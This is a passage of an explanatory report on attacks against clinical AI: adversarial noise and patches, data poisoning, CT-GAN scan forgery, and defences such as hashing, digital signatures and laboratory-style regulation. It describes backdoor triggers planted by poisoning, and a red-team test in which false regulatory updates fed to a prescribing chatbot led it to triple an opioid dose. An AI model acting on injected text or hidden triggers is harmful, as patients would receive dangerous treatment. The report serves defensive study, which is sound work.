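# Defending clinical AI against attack: prevention and detection after the fact

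## How clinical AI can be attacked, and what a defence can promise

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that doctors use to treat patients or that insurers use to decide what to pay for. Much of it consists of classifiers, which take in a scan, slide, photograph or insurance claim and return a label such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) or "no finding", usually with a score. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe uses throughout the diagnostic pathway, from screening to checking whether a treatment has worked.

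Classifiers make mistakes on their own, but people can also cause mistakes on purpose by tampering with the input, the training data or the model itself. Defenders want to prevent such attacks and, where they cannot, to establish afterwards that an attack happened and who did it. The concern entered medicine largely through *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), in which Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues fooled three image classifiers they had built and argued that the healthcare economy gives many people a reason to try the same.

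### From the scanner to the insurance claim

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital short of breath. A doctor orders a chest X-ray in the electronic health record, and a radiographer positions the patient and takes the image. Until then there is no file to tamper with, but whoever controls the scene controls what the image will show. Manipulating the scene is hard with a chest X-ray, because a strange object on the chest would show up and someone would ask about it. It is easier with a skin photograph taken by a clinic that earns more for one diagnosis than another.

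The scanner turns the detector's signal into a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file holds the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and the date. This step may already use AI. *Radiology vs. ransomware*, Keen's report from a 2026 meeting on imaging informatics, relays neuroradiologist Reza Forghani's warning that AI can affect how a scanner reconstructs an image and can add or remove artefacts. So the suppliers of the scanner and its software influence the image before any doctor sees it.

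Next the file crosses the hospital network to the PACS, the system that stores images and delivers them to the people and software that read them. An outside intruder has a good chance to attack here. Intruders can get onto hospital networks through phishing or stolen passwords, and discs and USB sticks can bring in malware. Researchers once intercepted scans on this part of the network during a penetration test that the hospital had authorised. A hospital insider with an administrator's account can attack without using any of these methods.

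A copy of the image goes from the PACS to the classifier, which returns a score, say 0.93 for pneumothorax. If the score is above a set threshold, the case moves up the radiologist's list. The company that supplied the model chose its training data and set its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its answers. A dishonest supplier, or someone who tampered with the supplier's data, could therefore have built in a fault long before this patient fell ill.

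The effect of tampering depends on where on this route it happens. If someone alters the image before it reaches the PACS, the radiologist and the classifier both work from the altered image, and there may be no clean original anywhere. If someone alters only the copy on its way to the classifier, the PACS still holds the original, and anyone who compares the two files will find the difference.

The radiologist then writes a report, or corrects a draft written by software, and billing staff turn the diagnosis into codes for the insurer. At this stage the attacker may be a respectable institution. Finlayson and colleagues describe a long struggle in American medicine between providers (hospitals and physicians) and insurers. Some providers "upcode" by choosing the codes that pay best, and insurers spend millions on finding codes they can refuse. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that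 put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. They also expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they would pay. A provider would then profit if an image scored slightly higher, and an insurer would profit if it scored slightly lower.

The provider is the hardest of these potential attackers to defend against, because it is authorised to take, store and submit the images.

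### The kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or chosen so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the best-studied version, the alteration is tiny. If *x* is an X-ray, represented as a list of pixel values, and *f* is the classifier, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*) and no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*. When *ε* is small enough, the two images look the same to a person, which is why Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* that radiologists may not see such attacks at all.

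The definition also covers inputs other than images. For example, every billing code in a set can be truthful while the combination causes a payment algorithm to produce an unusually high figure.

Other kinds of tampering change what the image shows. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) distinguishes them from adversarial changes by whether the medical content is altered. After an adversarial change, a diseased lung is still recognisably diseased, and only the model's output changes. Painting a tumour into a scan or substituting another patient's scan changes the content, and may deceive the radiologist as well as the software.

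An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that causes errors on many images. A person can place it in front of the camera without touching a computer.

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes will affect its answer most. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and must either probe the model from outside or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it carries over. Attackers had good reason to expect this to work in medicine, at least in 2018, when Finlayson and colleagues observed that nearly all the most successful published systems were adaptations of the same few general-purpose image networks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows what defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it.

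All of these attacks target a finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends describes triggers (a word, a phrase, an image pattern) that can lie dormant for months or years. A hospital that tests a model with a backdoor before buying it will probably find nothing wrong, because its test images do not contain the trigger.

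### Hashes and signatures

Many defences against tampering with files use two tools from cryptography. The simpler one is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common version, always gives 256 bits. The same file gives the same hash every time, and no one has shown a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

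Suppose the X-ray has five million pixels and a hash that begins 7c1e (an invented value). Someone raises the brightness of one pixel from 1,874 to 1,875. No radiologist could find the change. The new file's hash begins b904, and roughly half of its 256 bits differ from the old ones. Comparing the two hashes shows that something changed, but not what, where or by how much.

A hash alone stops only a careless tamperer, because anyone who can overwrite both the image and the hash stored beside it can compute a new hash for the altered image. To prevent this, the scanner can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file's hash. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. After the one-pixel change the old signature no longer fits, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid one for the new file, as long as the signature method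 is sound.

A valid signature shows only that a file is unchanged since someone with the key signed it. If a patch was in front of the camera, the scanner signed an image that includes the patch. A thief who copies the secret key can sign anything, and so can an insider who gets the scanner to sign an edited file. Another patient's signed X-ray will also pass unless the signature covers the patient's identity and a program compares that identity with the order. Compressing or resizing an image changes its hash, so the hospital has to check signatures before those steps or sign again after them.

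A program also has to run the check and refuse any file that fails. Finlayson and colleagues found in 2018 that American health record systems had no universally shared way to authenticate messages or verify that they had arrived intact.

### Five different promises

A defence can "protect" a classifier in several senses. The strongest is that the attack cannot succeed. Certified robustness, for example, guarantees mathematically that *f*(*x* + *δ*) equals *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* below a stated size. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, or an attacker who corrupted the model before anyone computed the guarantee. Signatures offer similar protection against an intruder on the network, as long as the intruder lacks the key.

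A more modest promise is that the attack costs more than it yields. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt works, *G* the gain, *C* the cost of making it, *q* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty. Cheating pays when

*pG* > *C* + *qF*.

A clinic might gain $400 from each successful false claim, succeed nine times in ten, spend $20 on each attempt and face a $50,000 penalty if caught. If auditors catch one attempt in 200, the clinic expects to gain $360 per attempt against $270 in costs and penalties, so it carries on. If they catch one in 100, expected costs and penalties rise to $520 and the fraud loses money. Tracing attacks afterwards can therefore prevent some of them, even if auditors block no claims. But this calculation assumes an attacker who wants money and has something to lose. The penalty *F* is close to zero for an intruder in a country that will not extradite, and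 the calculation does not apply to someone who wants to hurt a particular patient.

A defender may instead promise to detect the attack at once, before anyone acts on the false answer. Whether the defender can do so depends on the attacker's method. Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and catch a clinic that submits an image of somebody else's diseased retina. The same check would miss an adversarial change to the patient's own image, since the change need not alter the features that identify the patient.

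Proving an attack after the event is less urgent but requires more evidence. The investigator needs a record that existed when the attack took place and that the suspect could not edit, such as a signed original or a stored copy of exactly what the model received. Proof may be easy if the suspect is a radiographer with no access to the logs, but it may be hopeless if the suspect is a provider that runs both the PACS and the logs, unless someone else holds a copy. Expert review of the images is a poor substitute, because specialist radiologists disagree even on well-defined tasks, and an attacker who alters only borderline images can leave them without definite evidence of an attack.

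Identifying who carried out an attack is harder still. Logs and signatures identify an account or a key, so if the attacker used a stolen password, they point to the person it was stolen from. Some of the evidence is often in a vendor's systems, so the radiologist Benoît Desjardins, whom Keen quotes, tells hospitals to include a right of access to vendors' logs in their contracts.

None of these promises means much until its maker says which attacker it covers. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) adopts an older scheme from general machine-learning security that sorts attackers by what they know, what they want and what they can do. A claim about a defence should specify all three. Some studies are careful about this. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026), which concerns software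 that looks for malaria in blood samples, lists among its limitations that it tested only digital attacks, not patches that someone might print and lay on the blood smear, so a laboratory worried about tampering by its own technicians learns little from its results.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

A limited search for incidents from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed hostile attack on a clinical AI system in use. The search covered some web pages, preprints and medical papers, but not incident databases or regulators' files, so it may have missed cases.

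In the one claimed case, described in AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an intruder at an NHS trust in the East of England supposedly altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks, as they were on their way to a screening model. The account is unsigned and names neither the trust nor the vendor. It says the trust notified the data-protection and medical-device regulators, but a web search and a news search found no other trace of the event. It should not count as an incident unless one of those bodies confirms it.

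The closest thing to an attack on a live product was a test by the security firm Mindgard, reported in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard fed false regulatory updates to the public chatbot of Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot scheme. The chatbot then tripled a dose of the opioid OxyContin and listed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Mindgard had not tested the version that Utah runs, and Doctronic replied that its programmes exclude controlled substances whatever appears in a conversation. The target was also a language model, which takes both instructions and data as text, so the result is little evidence of how an X-ray classifier would fare.

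The rest of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from reasoning about them. Behrends reports on talks billed as "real-world cases", but one of their examples, a CT image with a hidden instruction to call the organ healthy, comes from a research paper. *No Evidence of Disease* is also an experiment, on dangerous errors in software that writes chest CT reports. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* states that its scenarios apply published findings to healthcare and are not documented incidents. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises threat models for clinical AI in general for relying mainly on laboratory demonstrations. It uses 1,214 records of techniques that 44 known attackers of healthcare used between 2017 and 2024, and argues that those attackers could reach the AI systems with the same techniques, unmodified.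 It does not establish whether any of them would want to alter a diagnosis once they had access.

Ordinary attacks on hospitals are well documented. According to Keen, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organisations in 2025. But Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the imaging informatics society's security committee, said that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments. One plausible reason nobody has caught criminals altering X-rays is that they don't need to, since ransomware makes money and upcoding works without any knowledge of neural networks.

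The other possibility is that such attacks happen and nobody recognises them. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they want payment. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* recounts that in Ireland in 2021, ransomware went off across all 54 acute hospitals eight weeks after one employee clicked on an email. If the intruders had altered images instead of encrypting them, the hospitals might have seen only some missed diagnoses that looked like ordinary error. Even after an obvious attack, the facts come out slowly. Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reported that one more NHS trust had confirmed the theft of its patients' data in a 2024 attack on a laboratory company.

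Reporting is also limited. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 of them, about one in seven, to the data-protection regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). The law doesn't require trusts to refer every breach, but they at least already know how to recognise one. The channels for reporting AI errors are newer. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported only in August 2026 that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, was opening its reporting network to them.

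## The 2018 experiment and the proposal to fingerprint images

Finlayson and colleagues built models for three tasks that are among the best-known successes of medical image classification. The models were meant to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye, pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. The researchers started each model from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on public collections of medical images.

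They scored the models by accuracy and by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their X-ray model reached 0.937, against 0.90 for a published system of the same kind. The retina model came close to its published counterpart (0.910 against 0.936), and the mole model fell somewhat short (0.858 against 0.91 to 0.94). The comparison is rough because the test images differed, but the models' performance was respectable.

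### What the attacks did

One attack added faint noise to each image, changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or a fiftieth of the range if black is 0 and white is 1. The researchers calculated the noise on the model under attack for the white-box version, and on a second model they had trained separately for the black-box version.

The other attack pasted an adversarial patch onto each image. The patch had to work in any position and at any rotation. As a control, the researchers also pasted in patches made from the ordinary medical images that the model had classified most confidently. The table gives each model's accuracy, with the AUROC in brackets.

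| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Noise, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Noise, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
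| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

An accuracy of 0% would be odd if the noise only obscured the images, because the classifiers would still get some right by chance. The diseased images scored lower than the healthy ones, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have sent almost none of these.

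The black-box noise did less damage to the mole classifier, whose accuracy was still 37.9%. But its AUROC was 0.071, which means its ranking of the images was almost completely reversed, and moving the threshold could not have corrected that.

With ordinary patches on the X-rays, the model's accuracy was still 92.1%, but its AUROC had dropped to 0.539, which is close to guessing. Both figures are possible only if most of the test X-rays belong to one class, so that a model can score well by giving the more common answer. Even an ordinary patch could therefore stop the model from telling sick chests from healthy ones. The adversarial patch also made the model give the answer the attacker wanted, which is the kind of control a fraudster needs.

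It is less clear how much of this would carry over to a hospital. The researchers attacked models they had built themselves, with no defences. Their black-box attacker used a substitute model with the same architecture as the target, which a real outsider would have to guess. They judged by eye that the noise was invisible and did not test it on a panel of doctors. They pasted the patches into image files and never photographed a physical one, although other researchers had fooled non-medical classifiers with physical objects.

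### Why medicine looked like an easy target

Part of the argument that medicine is especially vulnerable to attack is that its images are uniform, because radiographers position patients and set exposures in much the same way every time. Sceptics of attacks on self-driving cars had argued that a moving car's cameras capture a road sign from so many angles, and in such varied light, that an adversarial pattern would rarely keep working, but an attacker who alters a chest X-ray doesn't face that problem. The same uniformity might also help defenders, which is why Finlayson and colleagues thought defences built specially for medical images were promising.

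Another weakness is that doctors disagree about borderline images, so tampering with them is hard to prove. These are also the images for which a second opinion from a classifier is most useful.

Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013 most American hospitals still coded diagnoses with a 1978 edition of the international disease classification, although its successor had come out in 1990. By one estimate, the switch would cost a major health centre up to $20 million and take up to 15 years. If a weakness in a classifier takes nearly as long to fix, attackers will have years to exploit it.

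This last point also counts against the researchers' own remedies. They wrote that checking images at every stage of handling would be extremely costly and hard to implement. Their more modest proposal still required new equipment and new rules in institutions they had just described as slow to change.

### A hash at the moment of capture

The researchers' main proposal for infrastructure was that imaging devices should store a hash of every image as soon as they make it. Their example of a fraud shows how this might work. A Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent similar fraud, an insurer might refuse to pay for removing a mole unless a classifier confirms from a photograph that the operation is needed. A dishonest clinic could then add noise to its photographs of harmless moles to fool the classifier.

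With hashing, the camera computes a hash as it takes the photograph and sends the hash to a store that the clinic cannot edit. The clinic submits the photograph to the insurer, whose software computes a hash of the file it receives. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the file since the camera took the photograph. If they differ, the insurer can refuse the claim at once, or an investigator can use the mismatch later as evidence.

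Several parties would have to follow the scheme. Camera makers must build the function in, and clinics must use only cameras that have it, because the scheme can't show whether a photograph was altered if no hash was stored. Somebody other than the clinic has to keep the hashes. The insurer must also keep the exact file that its classifier processed, or at least that file's hash. But the insurer could also be the one altering images. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an insurer that adds noise to images of mildly diseased retinas so that it has to pay for fewer operations. The insurer's own record would then be of little use as evidence, so an outsider would need to hold a copy.

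The clinic could also dispute a mismatch by saying that it had only cropped the photograph. Nobody can reconstruct the original from its hash, so the insurer could not show that the original would have failed the test. A workable rule would therefore have to forbid all editing before submission or require clinics to keep the originals and produce them on request.

The most serious limitation, which the researchers stated themselves, is that the device hashes a patch in front of the camera along with the rest of the scene. They gave the example of an ophthalmologist who fixes a patch to the lens, which would make every patient appear to have the disease while every hash still matched.

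### Analysis by a third party

The second proposal was to have an independent organisation process and analyse the raw images. Neither the clinic nor the insurer would then run the classifier, so neither could alter its input images or output scores. This would stop the insurer from adding noise to retinal images, provided it never handles them before the analysis.

Third-party analysis would prevent tampering by the clinic only if the images are raw. A camera that sends each photograph straight to the third party gives the clinic no chance to edit the file. If the clinic uploads the photographs itself, the third party will analyse whatever it receives, including edited files. The patch on the lens also defeats this arrangement. In the researchers' example, the system that mistakes every image for a positive case belongs to a third party.

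Clinics would have to give up control of their images, and insurers would have to accept scores from a model they didn't choose. The analyst would need income that doesn't depend on pleasing either side. It would also become an attractive target, because corrupting its model would affect every clinic that used it.

### Rules like those for laboratories

Somebody has to impose these duties, and the researchers pointed to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the federal rules for American laboratories that test patients' samples. Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, traces the rules to negligent laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s. Missed diagnoses on Pap tests were a major concern. The rules limited how much work each employee could do and required quality checks.

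The comparison makes sense because neither a patient nor a doctor can tell from a test result whether the laboratory handled the sample properly. Regulators therefore set standards for handling. Similar rules for images could specify which devices must compute hashes, who stores the hashes and for how long, and who may handle a file between capture and analysis. The rules would bind hospitals and clinics directly and affect manufacturers indirectly, because their customers could no longer buy scanners that don't compute hashes.

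However, CLIA applies only to facilities that examine materials from the human body to produce diagnostic information, as the medical-device consultancy Innolitics explains in *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026). Such materials include a tissue sample on a slide but not a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph or a picture of a mole, so the existing rules would not cover any of the three classifiers in the experiment.

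### The price of a more robust model

Hashing and outside analysis do not change the classifier, so they do not reduce its accuracy. But in 2018, several methods that changed the model to make it harder to fool also made it less accurate on unaltered images. Finlayson and colleagues saw an ethical problem in deciding how many extra wrong diagnoses to accept in exchange for protection against attackers, and they asked developers to quantify the trade-off.

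A simple version of the sum is easy to write down. Let *a* be the ordinary model's accuracy on honest images and *b* its accuracy under attack. Let *a*′ and *b*′ be the same figures for the robust model, and let *t* be the share of images that someone has attacked. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall if

*t*(*b*′ − *b*) > (1 − *t*)(*a* − *a*′).

The X-ray classifier was 94.9% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under white-box noise. A robust version scoring 91.9% and 60% (invented figures) would be more accurate overall only if attackers altered more than about one image in 21. In a hospital that nobody attacks, it would make 300 more mistakes in every 10,000 X-rays.

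Those numbers make it hard to justify the robust model in an emergency department, where nobody has confirmed an attack. An insurer that screens claims from clinics with money at stake might reasonably choose differently. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally, although a missed pneumothorax can kill someone and a wrongly approved mole removal mostly wastes money and leaves a scar. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, as when an insurer keeps the savings from reduced fraud and honest patients bear the robust model's additional errors. Robust models have changed since 2018, so the figures would differ now, but the calculation is still necessary.

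### From images to insurance claims

In March 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues returned to the subject in *Science* with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. The article was for doctors and policymakers, and some of the new authors came from Harvard Law School and the MIT Media Lab. It focused less on images than on insurance claims, where providers already used upcoding and similar tactics against automated checks.

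Finlayson (2019) explained the change in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*. Critics had called the first paper's scenarios unrealistic, and he thought the criticism had some merit. Insurers were already using machine learning to approve or reject claims, but he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software for approvals. He still called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical.

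He also doubted that doctors would begin with the boldest frauds. Many who would never submit another patient's photograph might be comfortable slightly rotating a genuine one or choosing the most favourable of several. Rotation alone can change a classifier's answer, and the *Science* article treated it as an ethical grey area because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. Hashing photographs at capture doesn't prevent a doctor from choosing a favourable angle, but it might help against selective submission if the camera logs a hash for every photograph it takes. An investigator could then see, for example, that the clinic took twelve pictures of a mole and submitted one.

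Finlayson thought adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to being the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He worried more about models that fail on new kinds of patients, learn accidental patterns instead of signs of disease, or discriminate. He thought attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, pointing out that people had known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade but few had shown any wish to do it. He and his co-authors wrote the article largely because the hospital and insurance executives they met, who were investing heavily in machine learning, generally hadn't heard of adversarial examples.

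He advised asking whether the person who sends in the data wants something different from the person who runs the model. A clinic whose payment depends on the model's score has a reason to fool it. In many settings there is no such conflict, such as when a radiologist uses a classifier to sort the morning's X-rays.

The *Science* article was correspondingly cautious about regulation. It borrowed the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers left many problems for users to solve later instead of building solutions into the network. Rules written too early might defend against the wrong attacks and slow down useful software. The article also opposed keeping vulnerable models out of use until they were robust, since that would not happen soon and patients would lose the benefits in the meantime.

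They made an exception for small steps, such as hashing images at capture. This seems right, because the case for waiting is much weaker for records than for robust models. A hospital can install a better classifier after the first attack, but it cannot go back and hash the images it took before the attack, so any delay permanently reduces what investigators can prove. The article was less convincing on how hard the change would be. It said regulators could "easily" extend CLIA to cover such practices, given the political will, but a year earlier Finlayson and his co-authors had called standardisation across the health system an immense challenge.

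### What has come of the proposals

As of December 2026, no health system or regulator appears to have adopted hashing images at capture or third-party analysis to defend classifiers against tampering, though parts of both exist for other purposes.

Hashing is a common guard against accidental damage to files. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends computing hashes during capture and rechecking them regularly, because files can become corrupted in storage. Many archives still use MD5, an older hash function that is faster than SHA-256 but less secure. MD5 is good enough to detect errors from a failing disk, because those errors aren't designed to evade it. In the paper's example, the archive computes the hash when someone uploads the file, so a clinic that edits a photograph before uploading it would receive a valid hash of the edited version.

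The DICOM standard has allowed digital signatures on images since 2001, but *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) found that very few scanners could apply them. Hospitals did not ask for the function because most of their other equipment lacked it, and manufacturers did not offer it because hospitals did not ask. That finding is six years old, but in March 2026 RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reported that researchers were recommending signatures at capture as something yet to be introduced. The digital signatures now arriving in healthcare may serve a different purpose. Deans (2026), in *Before a hospital releases a record, what can HealthKERI verify?*, describes a South Carolina pilot that helps a provider verify the organisations it exchanges records with. Knowing who sent a scan is useful, but the sender may have altered it.

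The laboratory rules have been slow to change. In April 2019 the committee that advises the government on CLIA recommended that the term "materials" in the law cover all data from a patient's specimen, including images. A working group of the committee suggested in CLIAC (2024) that the government revisit the idea. Even that change would cover pictures of tissue samples but not X-rays.

In July 2026 CMS and CDC, two of the federal agencies responsible for the rules, asked for public comments on them. According to Innolitics, the agencies wanted to know how AI helps to interpret pathology slides and whether "data-only" facilities need certificates. These facilities are outside companies that interpret genetic data or digital images without handling specimens, and they are the closest existing thing to the third-party analysis that Finlayson and colleagues had in mind. But a company that a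 laboratory hires to read its slides is the laboratory's supplier, not a neutral party between the laboratory and an insurer, and it may be unable to tell whether the images are raw.

The request created no new duties. ADLM (2026), an association for laboratory medicine, replied that AI tools should meet the same standards of validation and monitoring as other laboratory tests. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reports that the College of American Pathologists already places clinical AI under the laboratory director's oversight. These checks can show that a model works on unaltered images, but a model that passes them can still fail completely on altered ones, as all three classifiers did in 2018. Stricter rules on handling images do not seem likely soon. The American Society for Clinical Pathology, which Sundling cites, expects CMS to follow the consultation with a proposal to loosen the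 laboratory rules.

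## Tampered scans and digital signatures on images

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues fooled software by adding noise to X-rays, but a doctor would still have seen the disease in the images. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tried to fool both software and doctors. They trained one neural network to add lung cancers to CT scans and another to remove them, and showed the results to three radiologists and a screening model. With a hospital's permission, they also broke into its radiology department to see whether an outsider could get at the scans.

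### Cancers added and removed

In the first trial, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience each read 80 complete scans from a public collection. The researchers had added cancers to 30 of the scans and removed every cancer from another 30. They left the other 20 unaltered, and half of those showed real cancers. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan and did not know about the tampering. The screening model, which had won a $1 million competition in 2017, analysed the same scans. The table counts patients, not individual tumours.

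| Reader | Saw cancer where researchers had added it (of 30) | Saw no cancer where researchers had removed it (of 30) | Read an untouched scan correctly (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 29 | 28 | 19 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Screening model | 30 | 26 | 20 |

The added cancers misled the radiologists in 89 of 90 readings (99%), and the removals did so in 81 of 90 (90%). Mirsky and colleagues give higher rates for removals, 94% in their introduction and 95.8% in their results section. They also describe the model as completely fooled, although it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients, so the counts are safer to rely on than their summaries.

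When the researchers asked afterwards, only one radiologist remembered anything odd, some noise at the site of one removal. The radiologists thought that all of the added cancers needed follow-up and about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The warning helped with added cancers, which now fooled them 70% of the time according to the results section and 60% according to the introduction. It hardly helped with removals, which still fooled them in 90% or 87% of cases. This makes sense, since a radiologist can examine a suspicious lump closely but has nothing to examine where one has been removed. Together, the three radiologists recognised two of the 30 removals they judged, and they wrongly suspected a removal at five of 23 other places.

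The forgeries had to be good to fool a radiologist. When the researchers simply pasted ready-made cancers into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also mistook three of ten genuine cancers for fakes.

Three readers and five scans of each kind are small samples. Mirsky and colleagues replied that the readers agreed so closely that adding more would hardly have changed the results. That is convincing for the first trial, but less so for the second, in which one radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several forgeries. Other radiologists might learn it too, with practice. A hospital would also run further tests on many patients whose scans had a cancer added, and a biopsy would find healthy tissue, but a patient whose cancer was removed from the scan may be sent home without further tests.

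### Asking radiologists to spot fakes

In a more recent study, published in the RSNA journal *Radiology* in March 2026, seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them real and half synthetic. ChatGPT made some of the fakes, which showed various parts of the body. RoentGen, an open-source image generator from Stanford, made the others, which were all chest X-rays.

The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake correctly 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Experience made no difference, although specialists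 in bones and joints did better than others.

Four general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, did about as well on the same images, scoring from 57% to 85%. Newer models have since replaced all four and may be better at spotting fakes, but image generators have improved as well. A better generator would not produce the flaws that the researchers listed as clues, such as overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines.

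An accuracy of 75% is even less useful than it looks, because fakes are presumably rare in a real hospital. Suppose that one X-ray in 1,000 is fake and that a radiologist correctly judges 75% of the real X-rays and 75% of the fakes. Among 100,000 X-rays, the radiologist catches 75 of the 100 fakes but also suspects 24,975 genuine X-rays. That is more false alarms than any department could investigate, and only about one suspicion in 334 is correct.

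Unlike CT-GAN's fakes, the ones in this study were whole images of no particular person, so software that compares a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones might reject them. Mickael Tordjman, the lead author, warned of lawsuits over invented fractures and of hackers getting into a hospital's network and inserting synthetic images.

### Encryption on the hospital network

In the CT-GAN test, the researchers came at night and took 30 seconds to attach a small hidden device to the CT scanner's network connection. They scanned a medical dummy, rather than using a real patient's images, to check that they could intercept and manipulate the scan.

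The scanner sent the dummy's scan across the network twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal viewing service. The other went to the PACS over TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, but the images were still readable. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The supplier of the PACS software, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because it was "not common practice". Some older scanners and databases don't support encryption. Some hospitals also wrongly assume that a PACS doesn't need it without a direct internet connection, but such a PACS is usually linked to the hospital's internal network, which is connected to the internet.

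Properly configured TLS would have defeated the device. It encrypts the data sent between two machines and adds a check that exposes any change on the way, so a device in the middle can neither read a scan nor alter it unnoticed. But TLS protects scans only in transit, so an intruder who controls the scanner's workstation, the PACS server or the radiologist's viewing software works with decrypted files.

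Hospitals can also make those machines harder to reach. In one quick search, Mirsky and colleagues found 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* lists surveys from 2015, 2019 and 2020 that each found hundreds, with the numbers rising over time. It recommends dividing the network so that a scanner can exchange data only with the few machines it needs. A data diode is a stricter barrier, a hardware device that lets data through in only one direction, but it doesn't work with DICOM's existing network protocol, which needs replies.

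The cost of the attack has been falling. The two CT-GAN networks took 26 hours each to train on a single graphics card, with free data, so by 2019 forging scans was already cheap for anyone with the skill. By 2026, making an X-ray that could fool radiologists required only a chatbot. Access is now the main obstacle for an outsider, and AI agents that can work their way through a network by themselves reduce that obstacle too. In the earlier inequality, *C* falls while the gain stays the same. Defences that rely on intruders being few or unskilled therefore get weaker, whereas encryption and signatures depend on who has the keys.

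### How a scanner signs an image

Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect their attack was for the scanner to sign every scan. Some PACS suppliers offered this function, but the researchers had never seen it in use.

A DICOM file is a list of data elements, such as the patient's name, the scanner's model and the pixel values. To sign it, the scanner selects the elements to cover and encodes them in a fixed way, so that another machine can later reproduce the same string of bits. It computes a hash of that string and uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature. It stores the signature in the file, together with a list of the covered elements and the name of the hash function.

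The current standard uses RSA signatures. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*. If *m* is the hash, padded to a standard length, the signature is

*s* = *m*ᵈ mod *n*,

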